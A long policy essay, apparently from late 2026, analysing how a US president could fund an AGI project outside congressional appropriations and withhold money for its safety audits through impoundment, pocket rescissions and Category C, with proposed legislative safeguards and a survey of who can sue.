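Companies are the largest outside source of money, and the rules on receipts barely apply to it because it never has to enter a government account. If a president could direct a tenth of the $725 billion that the four largest companies planned to spend in 2026, he would have more computing than he could buy with all the money he could lawfully move.

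The Energy Department already shares costs with companies in this way. In October 2025 it announced a $1 billion partnership with AMD for two AI supercomputers at Oak Ridge. The companies supply the machines and most of the capital, the department hosts the machines, and both sides use them. The law on cooperative research lets national laboratories accept a partner's money, staff and equipment, but not pay the partner. The military can also lease land on its bases and accept services as rent. A defence secretary might argue that computing time counts as rent, although the rent on a few hundred acres would not cover much computing time.

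Companies sometimes offer the government their products for almost nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their AI models for $1 in August 2025, presumably in the hope of larger contracts later. At such low prices, Congress could learn little from spending records about how much the government relies on a company.

The Defense Production Act lets a president press companies that do not volunteer. The regulations allow a company to reject a priority order if the government will not meet the company's usual prices and payment terms, so the Act does not provide free computing. The power to control who gets scarce materials is more useful to a president without money. He could order a chip maker to supply a favoured AI company first, and that company would pay. The Act requires findings of scarcity before he can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian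 market.

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. He wanted the military to be able to use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When the company refused, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might exploit. O'Keefe recounts that a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March.

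The injunction did not settle what the Defense Production Act allows, because the Pentagon had not issued an order under it. An order to sell the military an existing model would resemble the Act's ordinary uses, but an order to train a new version without its safeguards would be much harder to justify, since the company would have to make something it does not sell. A company may still give in to the threat of an order without finding out whether a court would uphold one, and Congress would then see no order or payment.

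A president could go further and seize a company's computers. President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, but the Supreme Court stopped him. Justice William Douglas reasoned that because the government must pay for property it takes, and only Congress can provide the money, only Congress can authorize the seizure.

Justice Douglas argued in the 1952 steel seizure case that only Congress could authorize a seizure because only Congress could pay for it. That argument has been weaker since 1956, when Congress created the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation that pays most court judgments against the government. If officials took $20 billion of computing under a statute that plausibly allowed it, the owner could sue for compensation and collect from the fund without another vote in Congress. But the owner would probably wait years for the money, and might lose if the court decided that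 the officials had acted without legal authority, so no lender would finance a new data centre on those terms.

### Money that an AGI might earn

An AGI that could do valuable work might eventually pay for its own development. Whether this would free the project from Congress depends on who owns the system. Suppose it earns $40 billion in a year:

- If the Energy Department sells the services, the $40 billion goes to the Treasury and the project's need for appropriations does not change.
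- If Congress has chartered a government corporation that may keep its revenue, the corporation can spend the $40 billion on whatever its charter allows. The Tennessee Valley Authority runs its power system this way, on what its customers pay for electricity. An agency cannot set up such a corporation without specific permission from Congress.
- If a private company owns the system, it can spend the $40 billion on the next training run without asking anyone in Congress.

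A president would therefore do best to leave the system with a company that follows his directions. Congress could respond by taxing the revenue, or by requiring any company that trains an AGI for the government to pay part of its earnings into the Treasury. Congress would be wise to do this early, because once the revenue exists, a president who depends on it can veto the bill, and the company will have a lot of money to spend on lobbying.

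### Iran-Contra

The Reagan administration showed in the 1980s how officials might use outside money to run a programme that Congress has refused to fund. In October 1984 Congress passed the strictest version of the Boland Amendment, which barred the CIA, the Pentagon and any other agency "involved in intelligence activities" from spending money to support the Contras' war in Nicaragua. Staff of the National Security Council then took over the support, with Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North leading the effort. Some officials argued that the amendment did not cover the council.

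Saudi Arabia gave the Contras about $32 million and Taiwan gave $2 million. The Sultan of Brunei sent $10 million, but it went to a stranger's Swiss bank account because somebody had mixed up two digits in the account number. Private American donors also gave money through a fundraiser who used White House briefings to impress them. North's associates also sold American missiles to Iran for much more than they paid the government for them. At least $3.8 million of the roughly $16 million surplus went to the Contras.

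The foreign gifts did not come from Congress, so a rider could restrict them only by restricting the use of appropriated funds for the salaries of the officials who asked for them. The missile profits came from selling government property, so the congressional committees that investigated the affair thought the money belonged in the Treasury.

The scheme came to light through events abroad and a Justice Department search, rather than through Congress's auditors. In October 1986 Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a supply plane and captured an American crew member, who described the operation. A month later a Lebanese magazine reported the arms sales. Justice Department officials then found a memorandum in North's office that described sending the profits to the Contras. Courts later overturned the convictions of North and his superior, John Poindexter, and President George H. W. Bush pardoned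 six other people.

North's network took in about $48 million, which would pay for roughly three and a half hours of frontier-scale computing. Swiss accounts and private donors could not fund a large AGI project, but officials would not need them, because foreign investors can lawfully put billions of dollars into American AI companies. An Abu Dhabi fund, MGX, was among the first backers of Stargate, the data centre venture that OpenAI announced at the White House in January 2025. If officials steered money like this into a project that Congress had refused to fund, they would have less to hide than North did, and it would be harder to say which law they had broken.

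### The funding gap for three kinds of project

The table shows how much a president would still need from Congress for each form of project, in billions of dollars for the first year. Each cost is roughly the midpoint of the range given earlier, and movable money is the earlier central guess of $5 billion. The other inputs are also guesses.

| Form of the project | Annual cost | In hand | Movable | Outside | Gap | Plausible range |
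|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classified effort | 10 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 to 13 |
| Government purchase of frontier-scale computing | 185 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 169 | 57 to 248 |
| Direction of companies that keep paying | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 3 |

The ranges combine each cost range with $0 to $2 billion in hand and $2 billion to $10.8 billion of movable money. Outside money is at most $1 billion for the secret project, because donors and investors would have to know about it. It is up to $50 billion for the frontier-scale purchase, on the generous assumption that Japan, South Korea and other investors build computing that the project can use. The last row shows no outside money because its cost already excludes what the companies pay.

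Congress keeps strong leverage over the frontier-scale purchase, because the president would still need $57 billion in new appropriations even on the assumptions that favour him most. Its leverage over the small classified effort depends on the president's luck and on how flexibly his lawyers interpret the law. He could pay for the first year without new appropriations if both favour him, but would need $13 billion in less favourable circumstances.

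The bottom row depends almost entirely on the companies' willingness to keep spending. If investors lost confidence and the four largest companies asked the government to cover a tenth of their planned $725 billion, the project's federal cost would rise from $3 billion to about $75 billion, and the gap would rise from zero to about $69 billion. The president would then have to ask Congress for the money.

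## The Impoundment Control Act and refusals to spend

When a president has to ask Congress for AGI money, lawmakers will probably want safeguards in return. Some cost nothing, such as a ban on connecting the system to a weapon, but others need funding, such as safety testing, outside audits and inspections inside the data centre. Suppose Congress appropriates $10 billion for a year of the project, with $9.6 billion for computing and $400 million for safeguards. A president who dislikes the safeguards could spend the computing money and withhold the rest. His officials would have little to fear from the Antideficiency Act, whose penalties are for spending too much.

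Budget lawyers use the word "impoundment" when the executive branch does not spend money Congress has appropriated, whether through open refusal, delay or inaction. The main law against it is the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. Since 2025 the Trump administration has found several ways to withhold money despite the Act.

### Nixon and the 1974 Act

Presidents before Richard Nixon had sometimes left money unspent, mostly because a job cost less than expected or Congress had given them a choice. Nixon used impoundment to shrink programmes he had failed to stop in Congress. In 1972 Congress overrode his veto of a clean-water law that provided up to $11 billion over two years to help cities build sewage works. He then told the Environmental Protection Agency to release no more than $5 billion of it. New York City sued, and in *Train v. City of New York* (1975) the Supreme Court held without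 dissent that the agency had to release the full amount. Because the Court relied on the wording of the clean-water law, it did not decide whether a president has a constitutional power to refuse to spend, and it has not decided that question since.

By then Congress had passed the Impoundment Control Act, which Nixon signed four weeks before he resigned. The Act is based on the premise that a president must commit the money Congress appropriates unless a law lets him withhold it, as GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* explains. To withhold money, he must send Congress a special message.

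In that message the president can propose a rescission, which would permanently cancel the money. He may do so for any reason, including dislike of the programme, and may withhold the money for 45 days while Congress considers a bill to cancel it. Senators cannot filibuster such a bill, according to the Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026). If Congress does not pass the bill in time, the president must release the money and may not propose cancelling it again.

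The president can also send Congress a special message reporting a deferral, which is a delay within the fiscal year. The Act permits deferrals only to provide for contingencies, to achieve savings from greater efficiency or changed requirements, or where another law specifically allows them. The original version let presidents defer money over policy disagreements, subject to a veto by either chamber. After *INS v. Chadha* held such vetoes unconstitutional, a federal appeals court ruled that the power to defer money for policy reasons was invalid without the veto, and Congress wrote that result into the Act in 1987.

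Under these rules, a president could lawfully ask Congress to cancel the $400 million for safeguards, but could not lawfully withhold the money on the grounds that auditors were slowing the project down.

### Delays that GAO accepts

Agencies often spend late for innocent reasons, such as a contractor's protest, a slow environmental review or a shortage of grant applicants. GAO calls this a programmatic delay. As long as the agency is taking reasonable steps to carry out the programme, GAO does not treat the delay as an impoundment, and the president doesn't have to report it. The term comes from GAO's decisions rather than from the Act, and its limits are disputed.

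In 2019 OMB held back $214 million of military aid to Ukraine and described the hold as a programmatic delay. GAO rejected that description in January 2020 because OMB had acted for policy reasons. In 2021 GAO accepted a pause in border wall construction under President Biden because officials were working through legal requirements before spending the money. Many Republicans saw a double standard. The two cases do differ, but largely in the officials' reasons, and officials choose which reasons to write down.

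An AGI project would give the Energy Department plenty of plausible excuses for delaying spending on safety testing. Testers need security clearances, access to an unfinished model and some agreement about what to test. The department could spend eleven months drafting standards for them, and an outsider would struggle to prove that it was stalling. It might also dismiss the testers. In July 2025 GAO found no violation of the Act in staff cuts at three oversight offices in the Department of Homeland Security, including its civil rights office and its ombudsman for immigration detention. A department may therefore be able to empty an oversight office without breaking this particular law.

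### The inspectors general's council

The closest case to a president withholding money from an AGI project's safeguards began in September 2025. Inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct from within federal agencies. A small body, the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, trains their staff and reviews complaints against them. It also supports the websites of 28 of their offices, including those at the Energy Department and the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a letter by House Democrats Garcia and Raskin (2025).

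The council costs very little. In its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*, CIGIE requested $22.5 million, most of it to be contributed by the offices of inspectors general. The money goes into a no-year fund, so it remains available during a shutdown and after the fiscal year ends. In late September, OMB told the council it would not release any of the fund for the year starting on 1 October.

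OMB did little to hide its motive. A spokesman told MeriTalk that inspectors general had "become corrupt, partisan, and in some cases, have lied to the public" (*Trump Administration Halts Funding for Federal Watchdog Council*). Whether or not that is true, the Act does not permit a deferral for that reason. Two Republican committee chairs, Collins and Grassley (2025), wrote to OMB on 29 September to object to what OMB had called a "policy decision". They pointed out that Congress had already provided the money and that OMB could review the council's work without closing it.

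The websites and whistleblower hotlines of at least 15 inspectors general immediately went offline, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it* (2025). Several offices put up temporary sites. An engineer who wanted to report a skipped safety test that month might have had trouble finding anyone to report it to.

The senators' pressure worked in part. On 18 November, after about seven weeks, Grassley announced that OMB had released nearly $4.3 million to keep the council running until the end of January. OpenOMB's *Inspectors General Council Fund* shows that OMB put off the remaining $23.3 million of the fund's $27.6 million until fiscal 2027. A later version lists $36.4 million set aside out of $55.4 million. By then, OMB had released about $14.4 million for the year in quarterly instalments, excluding $4.6 million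 that the council has to pass on to a committee on pandemic fraud. The $14.4 million was a little under two thirds of the council's planned budget.

OMB did this through Category C, which reserves money for a later fiscal year. Category C has ordinary uses, such as keeping an agency from spending five years of money in the first year. The Biden administration had used it to reserve 43% of the council's fund, but Ford and Lindgrensavage (2026) report in *Breaking Down OMB’s Growing Use of Category C* that the share had risen to 69% by March 2026. Outside the 2025 reconciliation law, they found Category C in 64 accounts where OMB had not used it in any year with public records. In 25 of those accounts, it amounted to a cut that the president had already proposed. They argue that OMB may be violating both the Antideficiency Act and the Impoundment Control Act, because neither allows it to reserve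 money over a policy disagreement.

OMB has rapidly increased its use of Category C in the Pentagon's apportionments. Ford and Lindgrensavage counted none that used it in fiscal years 2022 to 2024, seven in fiscal 2025, and 103 in the first four months of fiscal 2026, all for money from the reconciliation law. In an immigration enforcement account, OMB released funds on the condition that the agency buy five particular aircraft. It could control an AGI project's budget just as closely, for example by releasing money for chips in October and leaving the money for safety until the following year.

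Giving that safety money no expiry date would not necessarily protect it. The council's fund had no expiry date, and OMB kept postponing the spending.

### A pocket rescission by the calendar

If the safety money does have an expiry date, the president can wait for it. In a pocket rescission he asks Congress to cancel money so late in the fiscal year that it expires before the 45 days are up. President Trump has done this twice:

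| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $4.9 billion, foreign aid | $810 million, mostly domestic programmes |
| Request sent | 28 August | 25 September |
| Last day to commit the money | 30 September | 30 September |
| Days between the two | 33 | 5 |
| Earliest end of the 45 days | 12 October | 9 November |

On 28 August 2025 an appeals court partly lifted an order that had required the administration to make foreign aid money available. Within hours Trump sent his request, and OMB then withdrew the money from the agencies. Congress had until 12 October to decide, or later if either chamber took a long recess, because the Act does not count those days. But the agencies' power to sign new grants and contracts with the money expired on 30 September. Congress never voted on the request, and the money stayed frozen until it was too late to use it.

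The Cato Institute observes that this reverses the effect of congressional inaction. If Congress does not act on a request sent in March, the president must release the money, but if it does not act on one sent in late August, the money expires. A single chamber can therefore help the president by refusing to act, whereas elsewhere in the budget its refusal can stop him. In 2026 the White House sent its request nine days after the House had announced that it would not return until November.

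A pocket rescission also needs money that agencies have not yet committed, so the withholding usually has to start months before the request. Susan Collins complained that OMB had "intentionally withheld these funds for months" before the 2026 request (CBS News, *Trump cancels nearly $1 billion in spending approved by Congress*). She said the delay was itself an impoundment, which OMB had failed to report (Los Angeles Times, *Trump uses rare authority to claw back nearly $1 billion*, 2026).

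In the invented AGI budget, OMB would use this method by releasing the $9.6 billion for computing on the first day and holding back the $400 million for auditors. It would ask for a detailed spending plan, send the plan back twice, and in early September ask Congress to cancel the money. The auditors would never arrive, but the department would already have signed its contract for the cluster.

### The argument over the statute

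OMB and GAO disagree about how to read section 1012(b) of the Act, under which money proposed for rescission "shall be made available for obligation unless" Congress passes a bill to cancel it within the Act's 45-day period. The Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025) explains both readings.

GAO reads the sentence as requiring the president to release the money unless Congress has cancelled it. He can't release money that has already expired, so he must release it while agencies still have time to spend it sensibly, even if the 45 days have not run out. The time they need varies by programme. An agency can renew a software licence in a day, but a competition to choose independent AI auditors might take half a year.

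OMB replies that the Act allows 45 days of withholding and does not require those days to end before the funds expire. Its best evidence is the section on deferrals, where Congress expressly barred a president from carrying a delay past the end of the fiscal year. The section on rescissions has no such bar, and OMB infers that Congress left it out deliberately.

That is a respectable argument from the text, and GAO's record gives it a little support. GAO's *What is a “Pocket Rescission” and is It Legal?* (2025) acknowledges that the agency's position has evolved since the 1970s, and its current analysis dates from 2018. The administration also cites a 1977 precedent under President Carter, but it is weak because Carter sent his request well before the last 45 days of the fiscal year.

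GAO still has the better case. OMB's reading implies that Congress, having just watched Nixon refuse to spend billions, passed a law against the practice but allowed it every year from the middle of August. That reading would also make the limit on repeat requests nearly pointless, since a president could cancel the money with the first request.

### The argument over the Constitution

GAO also maintains that a pocket rescission lets a president change a law without Congress. If a law makes money available until 30 September, a president who freezes it in August has in effect moved the date. GAO compares this to the Line Item Veto Act of 1996, which let presidents cancel individual items after signing a spending bill. The Supreme Court struck that law down in 1998. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican appropriator, made the same comparison in Roll Call's *Appropriators seek ways to curb Trump’s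 spending cancellations* (2026), calling the tactic "almost the same thing". The administration answers that the tactic repeals nothing, because the money expires on the date Congress chose.

Russell Vought, the budget director, goes much further, and told senators at his confirmation hearings in January 2025 that he considered the Impoundment Control Act unconstitutional. Mark Paoletta, OMB's general counsel in both Trump administrations, has made the fullest case for this view. He argues that an appropriation limits spending but doesn't require it, and that presidents withheld money for most of American history before Congress objected. One of his examples is Thomas Jefferson, who reported in 1803 that he had not spent the $50,000 Congress provided for gunboats because the Louisiana Purchase had removed the need for them.

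Jefferson's example gives little support to a broad power to refuse to spend, because Congress had authorized him to build up to fifteen gunboats and so had left the number to him. Nobody disputes that a president may spend less when the law gives him the choice. Whether he may do so when the law uses the word "shall" is a harder question, and the older authorities weigh against it. In 1838, in a case about money that Congress had ordered the postmaster general to pay to some mail contractors, the Supreme Court rejected the idea that a president's duty to carry out the laws includes a power to forbid their execution. In 1969 William Rehnquist, then a Justice Department lawyer under Nixon and later chief justice, concluded that neither reason nor precedent supported a broad constitutional power to refuse to spend.

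Rehnquist thought, however, that a president might have a stronger claim if an order to spend interfered with his powers as commander in chief or over foreign affairs. A president who ran an AGI project through the Pentagon would use this argument. He could refuse to pay for civilian auditors inside a military data centre on the grounds that they would intrude on his command. Courts might be reluctant to second-guess him. When the Supreme Court let the 2025 foreign aid freeze stand, it gave weight to the possible harm to the president's conduct of foreign affairs. The argument would be much weaker against auditors at an Energy Department laboratory building a scientific computer.

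The constitutional theory remains largely untested, partly because the White House has not needed it. To justify the pocket rescissions, the White House has relied on the Act itself, claiming that the Act allows whatever it does not expressly prohibit.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Trump also used the Act in the ordinary way. On 3 June 2025 he asked Congress to cancel about $9.4 billion, most of it for foreign aid and the rest for public broadcasting. Congress had time to debate the request, dropped a few hundred million dollars and passed the rest, about $9 billion, in July. The Congressional Research Service notes that no president had obtained a rescission law this way since 1992. The Cato Institute's *Republicans Should Cut Waste While Avoiding Pocket Rescissions* (2026) points out that these cuts were eleven times the size of the 2026 pocket rescission and that nobody could challenge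 them in court.

The $4.9 billion freeze followed a month later. In June 2026 House Democrats questioned Vought about slow releases of money, and Talking Points Memo's *Vought Claims OMB Won't Try to Force Congress to Approve More Rescissions* (2026) reported that he did not rule out further requests. The next request came on the evening of Friday 25 September. It covered $810 million across 11 accounts, including $567 million for services to refugees and other migrants. Smaller amounts came from housing counselling, education for migrant students, and a Justice Department office that works to reduce racial tension.

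Four days later, GAO concluded in decision B-338788, published as *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026), that the request did not permit the president to withhold the money past the end of the fiscal year. GAO said this holds "regardless of size". Vought dismissed the decision the same day. In a post quoted in Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026), he called GAO "hyper partisan" and accused it of judging presidents by their party.

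GAO's recent decisions do not support that. Of ten impoundment decisions it lists, most of them about the second Trump administration's actions, four found a violation, four found none, and two found violations on some issues but not others. The violations involved money for medical research grants and the Head Start preschool programme, among other things. GAO cleared the Energy Department over its handling of wind power and the Interior Department over a pause in water recycling grants.

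According to Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback* (2026), the money expired on 30 September, except for $56 million of housing grants whose deadline a judge had paused, and states and grant recipients had filed several lawsuits by 2 October.

Most senior appropriators condemned the cancellation, but Republicans did not all agree. Senator John Kennedy, also an appropriator, said that Congress ought to cut such spending itself but that he was glad Vought was doing it. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, told the Associated Press that many Republicans agreed with some of the cuts (*Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*, Boston 25 News). He expected the courts to make the final decision on the method. Lisa Murkowski, a Republican appropriator from Alaska, thought relying on the courts was a poor plan and told Roll Call that "Congress needs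 to save ourselves."

The $810 million is a small sum by federal standards, but AGI safeguards would be cheap too. The entire $400 million in the hypothetical budget is about half that sum.

### Trading votes for safeguards

Spending bills usually pass because each side gets something it wants, and impoundment lets the president keep the spending he wanted and withhold the rest. A senator who votes for $9.6 billion of computing in return for $400 million of safeguards has to estimate how much of the $400 million OMB will release. If she thinks OMB is as likely to withhold all of it as to release all of it, she can expect $200 million on average. She also has to deliver her side of the deal first. Her vote is final when the bill passes, and the department can sign the computing contract within weeks, but she does not learn until September whether the auditors were funded.

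A president with loyal majorities in Congress can get funding cancelled through an ordinary rescission bill, without a pocket rescission. The original appropriations deal needs 60 votes in the Senate, but a rescission bill needs only a simple majority. In July 2025, Senate Republicans passed the $9 billion rescission package with 51 votes and no Democrats. A future majority could lawfully cancel an AGI project's safety budget the same way, a few months after the minority had voted for the project.

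Refusing to spend money on safeguards can also hurt the president. If lawmakers stop believing that safeguards will survive, some who would have accepted a funded and supervised project will vote against any project. A president who needs new money every year therefore has a reason to keep his promises, but one who already has several years of funding has much less reason to.

Negotiators can write the bargain so that withholding hurts the president as well. The most direct method is to tie the two sums together:

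> None of the funds provided for computing may be obligated until the Secretary has obligated not less than $400,000,000 for the independent testing and audits required by this Act.

OMB could still refuse to release the safety money, but then the department could not buy its chips. The tighter sample rider on training runs works similarly, because if the auditor isn't paid, there is no report and the ban stays in place. Both provisions assume that the executive branch obeys spending bans, but officials risk more by breaking a ban than by withholding money.

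Prohibitions also help where they are possible, because a president can weaken an inspection programme by withholding its funds but can't lift a ban on weapons use that way. Congress could require the computing contractor to pay for the audits out of the contract price, so that any money spent on computing would also fund the audits. The contractor must then have no power to choose or dismiss the auditor.

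Congress could also put the testers in the legislative branch, as O'Keefe's proposed research office would. OMB does not apportion that branch's money, so a president would find it harder to use a pocket rescission there, although Cato lists GAO among the possible targets. The testers could examine a model and publish what they found, but they could not order a halt, because the Constitution does not let Congress's agents carry out the laws. They would also need a legal right to enter the data centre.

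### Proposed amendments

The simplest proposals would set an earlier deadline. Brendan Boyle, the senior Democrat on the House Budget Committee, has sponsored a bill that would make OMB release money at least 90 days before it expires, which means by 2 July for money that expires on 30 September. Other Democrats wanted to bar cancellation requests in the last quarter of the fiscal year. Republican leaders rejected the idea before the 2026 request, according to a Politico report quoted in The UnPopulist's *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services*. They also refused to extend the life of the foreign aid money that Trump had frozen in 2025.

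A 90-day rule would give an AGI project's safety office the summer to sign its contracts but would not require it to sign them. An energy secretary who shared the president's dislike of auditors could accept the money in July and let it lapse in September, blaming a programmatic delay. The Congressional Research Service mentions a stronger option, in which the law would treat money proposed for rescission as already committed so that it does not expire while Congress decides. Congress could also set a deadline for the department to sign the audit contracts. It set similar deadlines for a few grant programmes in the fiscal 2026 spending laws.

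None of these changes would have helped the council of inspectors general, because its money never expires. To protect such funds, Congress would have to restrict OMB's use of Category C, for example by requiring a special message whenever OMB reserves more than a set share of an oversight body's money.

*Congress Must Enact Strong Guardrails for 2027 in Spending Bills* (2026), from the left-leaning Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, reports that the administration frequently ignored fiscal 2026 guardrails that had no means of enforcement or appeared only in committee reports. The Center wants limits that are in the text of the law and apply to every agency, partly because clear text helps people who sue.

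The November elections improved the chances of such a limit. In September, Collins was considering language on pocket rescissions for the fiscal 2027 bills. She then lost her seat. Patty Murray, who has complained that Republicans blocked similar language before, is set to take over the Senate Appropriations Committee. Akin expects Murray and DeLauro to insist on restrictions. According to Steptoe, Murkowski is seeking the committee's top Republican post. She wants to revisit the 1974 Act as a whole.

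Trump can veto a separate bill to amend the Act, so Congress will probably have to put the restrictions in a spending law he needs. The stopgap that OMB is preparing for would delay that negotiation until as late as 31 March. If the final law contains no such restrictions, Trump will be able to attempt another pocket rescission, this time of one-year money for fiscal 2027, from mid-August.

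## Who can enforce spending law in court

If a president withholds an AGI project's safety money, or pays for the project from an account that Congress has closed to it, a court can act only if someone sues. The plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the decision caused and that a court order could repair. The plaintiff also needs a cause of action, which is a legal right to bring that type of claim. Most people who sue federal agencies get theirs from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 law that lets them ask a judge to set aside an agency's unlawful or arbitrary decisions.

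A president who refuses to spend money usually injures someone easy to identify, such as a charity or state that was expecting it, but when he spends money that Congress refused him, the main loser is often Congress itself. An AGI project would mostly produce disputes over unauthorized spending, which few people could challenge in court.

| Plaintiff | To make the president spend | To stop him spending |
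|---|---|---|
| Grant recipients and contractors | Clear injury, but the Impoundment Control Act may bar the claim | Possible if the project hurts them directly, for example through a lost contract |
| States | Clear injury when they lose grants | Possible if the money came from projects in the state |
| One chamber of Congress | Doubtful | Fairly good, but no binding precedent |
| Individual members | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
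| Comptroller General | Express power in a statute | No such power |

### The foreign-aid case

The leading recent case began after Trump froze foreign aid on 20 January 2025. Groups that held aid grants and contracts sued, and on 13 February Judge Amir Ali ordered the administration to lift the freeze. *The Supreme Court’s Decision in AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition*, a fact sheet from Public Citizen, whose lawyers represented some of the groups, says the government failed to comply and Ali then gave it 36 hours to pay for finished work. On 5 March the Supreme Court declined to cancel that order, which covered nearly $2 billion, according to SCOTUSblog's *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition*. Four justices dissented.

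Those groups had already done the work, but it was less clear whether anyone could make the administration commit money for new work. Ali thought so, mainly on constitutional grounds, but on 13 August the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, overturned that part of his order by two votes to one. In the majority opinion, Henderson (2025) treated the case as a dispute over statutes, which the groups could not turn into a constitutional claim. Fox News reported that she also found that the Impoundment Control Act ruled out suits under the APA, which left only the Comptroller General able to sue. Roll Call's *Court limits funding lawsuits to GAO* quotes her reasoning that Congress would not have designed such an elaborate process between the branches and silently left "a backdoor for citizen suits". Judge Florence Pan, dissenting, accused the majority of ignoring "constitutional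 alarm bells".

Fifteen days later, the D.C. Circuit judges amended their opinion in *Global Health Council v. Trump* (2025), deleting the sentence that ruled out suits under the APA. In his next ruling for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), Ali read the amended opinion as leaving the groups free to argue under the APA that the administration had broken the appropriations acts themselves. On 3 September he ordered the administration to commit about $10.5 billion before the money expired at the end of the month. The sum included $4 billion that Trump had just asked Congress to cancel in his first pocket rescission.

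The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend this order in *AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition v. United States Department of State* (2025). On 26 September, four days before the deadline, the Supreme Court suspended the order as it applied to the $4 billion in *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* (2025). The majority thought the government had shown, at that early stage, that the Impoundment Control Act probably barred these groups from using the APA to enforce an appropriation. The Court called this a "preliminary view" and said it was not a final decision on the merits.

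The order therefore did not settle whether pocket rescissions are lawful or whether a president has a constitutional power to refuse to spend. It also left open whether people can sue on grounds other than the APA, and whether the Comptroller General can. But the plaintiffs had needed an answer by 30 September. Tillman (2025) reports in *Supreme Court Lets Trump Keep Freeze on Expiring Foreign Aid* that Ali had signalled he might extend the deadline, but it was unclear whether he still could with his order on hold.

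Justice Elena Kagan dissented with two colleagues, and she had the better reading of the Act. The Act states that it does not affect anyone's claims in a lawsuit over an impoundment. Congress wrote that sentence when New York City and others were suing Nixon and mostly winning, so it is very unlikely that Congress meant the Act to end such suits.

### Grants and the Court of Federal Claims

Two other Supreme Court orders in 2025 sent grant recipients to the Court of Federal Claims. *Department of Education v. California*, in April, concerned teacher-training grants, and *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, in August, concerned nearly $800 million in medical research grants. In both, a majority thought that a demand for money under a cancelled grant was probably a contract claim, which belongs in that court. The Court of Federal Claims can award damages but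 generally cannot order an agency to restart a grant. The August order left the lower court free to rule on the policy behind the cancellations, so a university may need one lawsuit against the policy and another for its money.

Suppose the Energy Department gave a university $40 million to test an AGI for dangerous behaviour, then cancelled the grant because the first results were bad. The university might eventually win damages, but by then the department could have been using the system for years without finishing the tests.

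### The lawsuits of 2026

Ten nonprofit groups sued over the second pocket rescission on 29 September 2026, one day before the money expired. The National Urban League's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) concerns $56.1 million for housing counselling, almost all of what Congress had provided for the programme. The groups claim that the administration cancelled the money to punish them for their views. The White House had called one of them "a radical left NGO". A claim of retaliation for speech rests on the First Amendment, not on spending law, so the groups can bring it despite Henderson's ruling.

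Judge Jia Cobb suspended the deadline late on 30 September without deciding who was right. *US Judge blocks housing grant cuts while anti-DEI challenge proceeds* (Hood-Nuño, 2026) quotes her as "not presently in a position to grant or deny" the broader request. The government objected that courts cannot override deadlines set by Congress (Miller, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump's efforts to cut $56M in housing funding*). That would be right if the money had already expired, but the D.C. Circuit has long let judges preserve money when someone sues before it expires. Cobb heard arguments in late November and had not ruled by the end of the month, according to *NC housing counseling programs face funding cuts in federal grant dispute* (Public Radio East, 2026). Some counselling agencies had already cut staff and opening hours because of the delays.

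Groups that fight housing discrimination did better by suing earlier. The housing department planned to send another $56 million to five organizations, most of which did not work in that field. The groups sued in July, and on 26 August Judge Myong Joun restored the previous plan, according to RISMedia's *Judge Blocks HUD From Upending Fair Housing Program* (2026). It also helped that the department still meant to spend the money, so it could not easily call the case an impoundment dispute.

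Seven states, including California and Michigan, also sued over the pocket rescission on 30 September, Roll Call reported. They chose a federal court in California, which does not have to follow Henderson's ruling. When the full D.C. Circuit (2025) considered whether to rehear the foreign-aid case, one judge wrote that Henderson's reasoning conflicted with a decision of the appeals court that covers California. The states still have to overcome the Supreme Court's preliminary view, and there appears to have been no ruling in their case by early December.

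States have won more often when they challenged conditions on grants, but those wins do not always last. In November 2025 a coalition challenged new rules for more than $3 billion of homelessness funding and won in June 2026, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Wins Case Protecting Billions of Dollars for States*. An appeals court lifted an order in the dispute, and the states tried again on different grounds. In November 2026 Judge Mary McElroy ruled for them and told the housing department to award the money by 31 December, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's Housing Rules Risked Penalising Domestic Abuse Shelters*. The department may appeal.

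### Private suits to stop an AGI project

Suppose the Pentagon moves $5 billion into a training run that Congress has forbidden. Taxpayers cannot sue, because under *Richardson* a complaint that every citizen shares is not enough. People who live near the data centre might complain of noise or pollution. But the groups that challenged the border wall and the White House ballroom also had local injuries, and the Supreme Court let construction continue in both cases because it doubted the groups' right to sue. In the wall case, the government argued that hikers and landowners cannot enforce the limit on Pentagon transfers because the limit exists to protect Congress. The same argument would apply to the data centre's neighbours.

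A state might have a better claim if the $5 billion came from projects on its territory. In 2020, a federal appeals court in California let several states challenge the use of military construction money for the wall, partly because cancelled projects would cost them tax revenue. An appeals court in the South ruled that El Paso County could not sue, even though the Pentagon had postponed a project at an army base there. Judges may therefore disagree about whether a shipyard town can sue over money moved to an AGI project.

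A rival AI company may be the private plaintiff with the best chance of stopping the work. A company that loses a bid for a federal contract can file a protest with GAO, which normally stops work on the contract for up to 100 days, although the agency can override the pause for urgent reasons. The company can also sue in the Court of Federal Claims, as Amazon did in 2019 after the Pentagon awarded Microsoft a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. A judge stopped the work in February 2020, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021.

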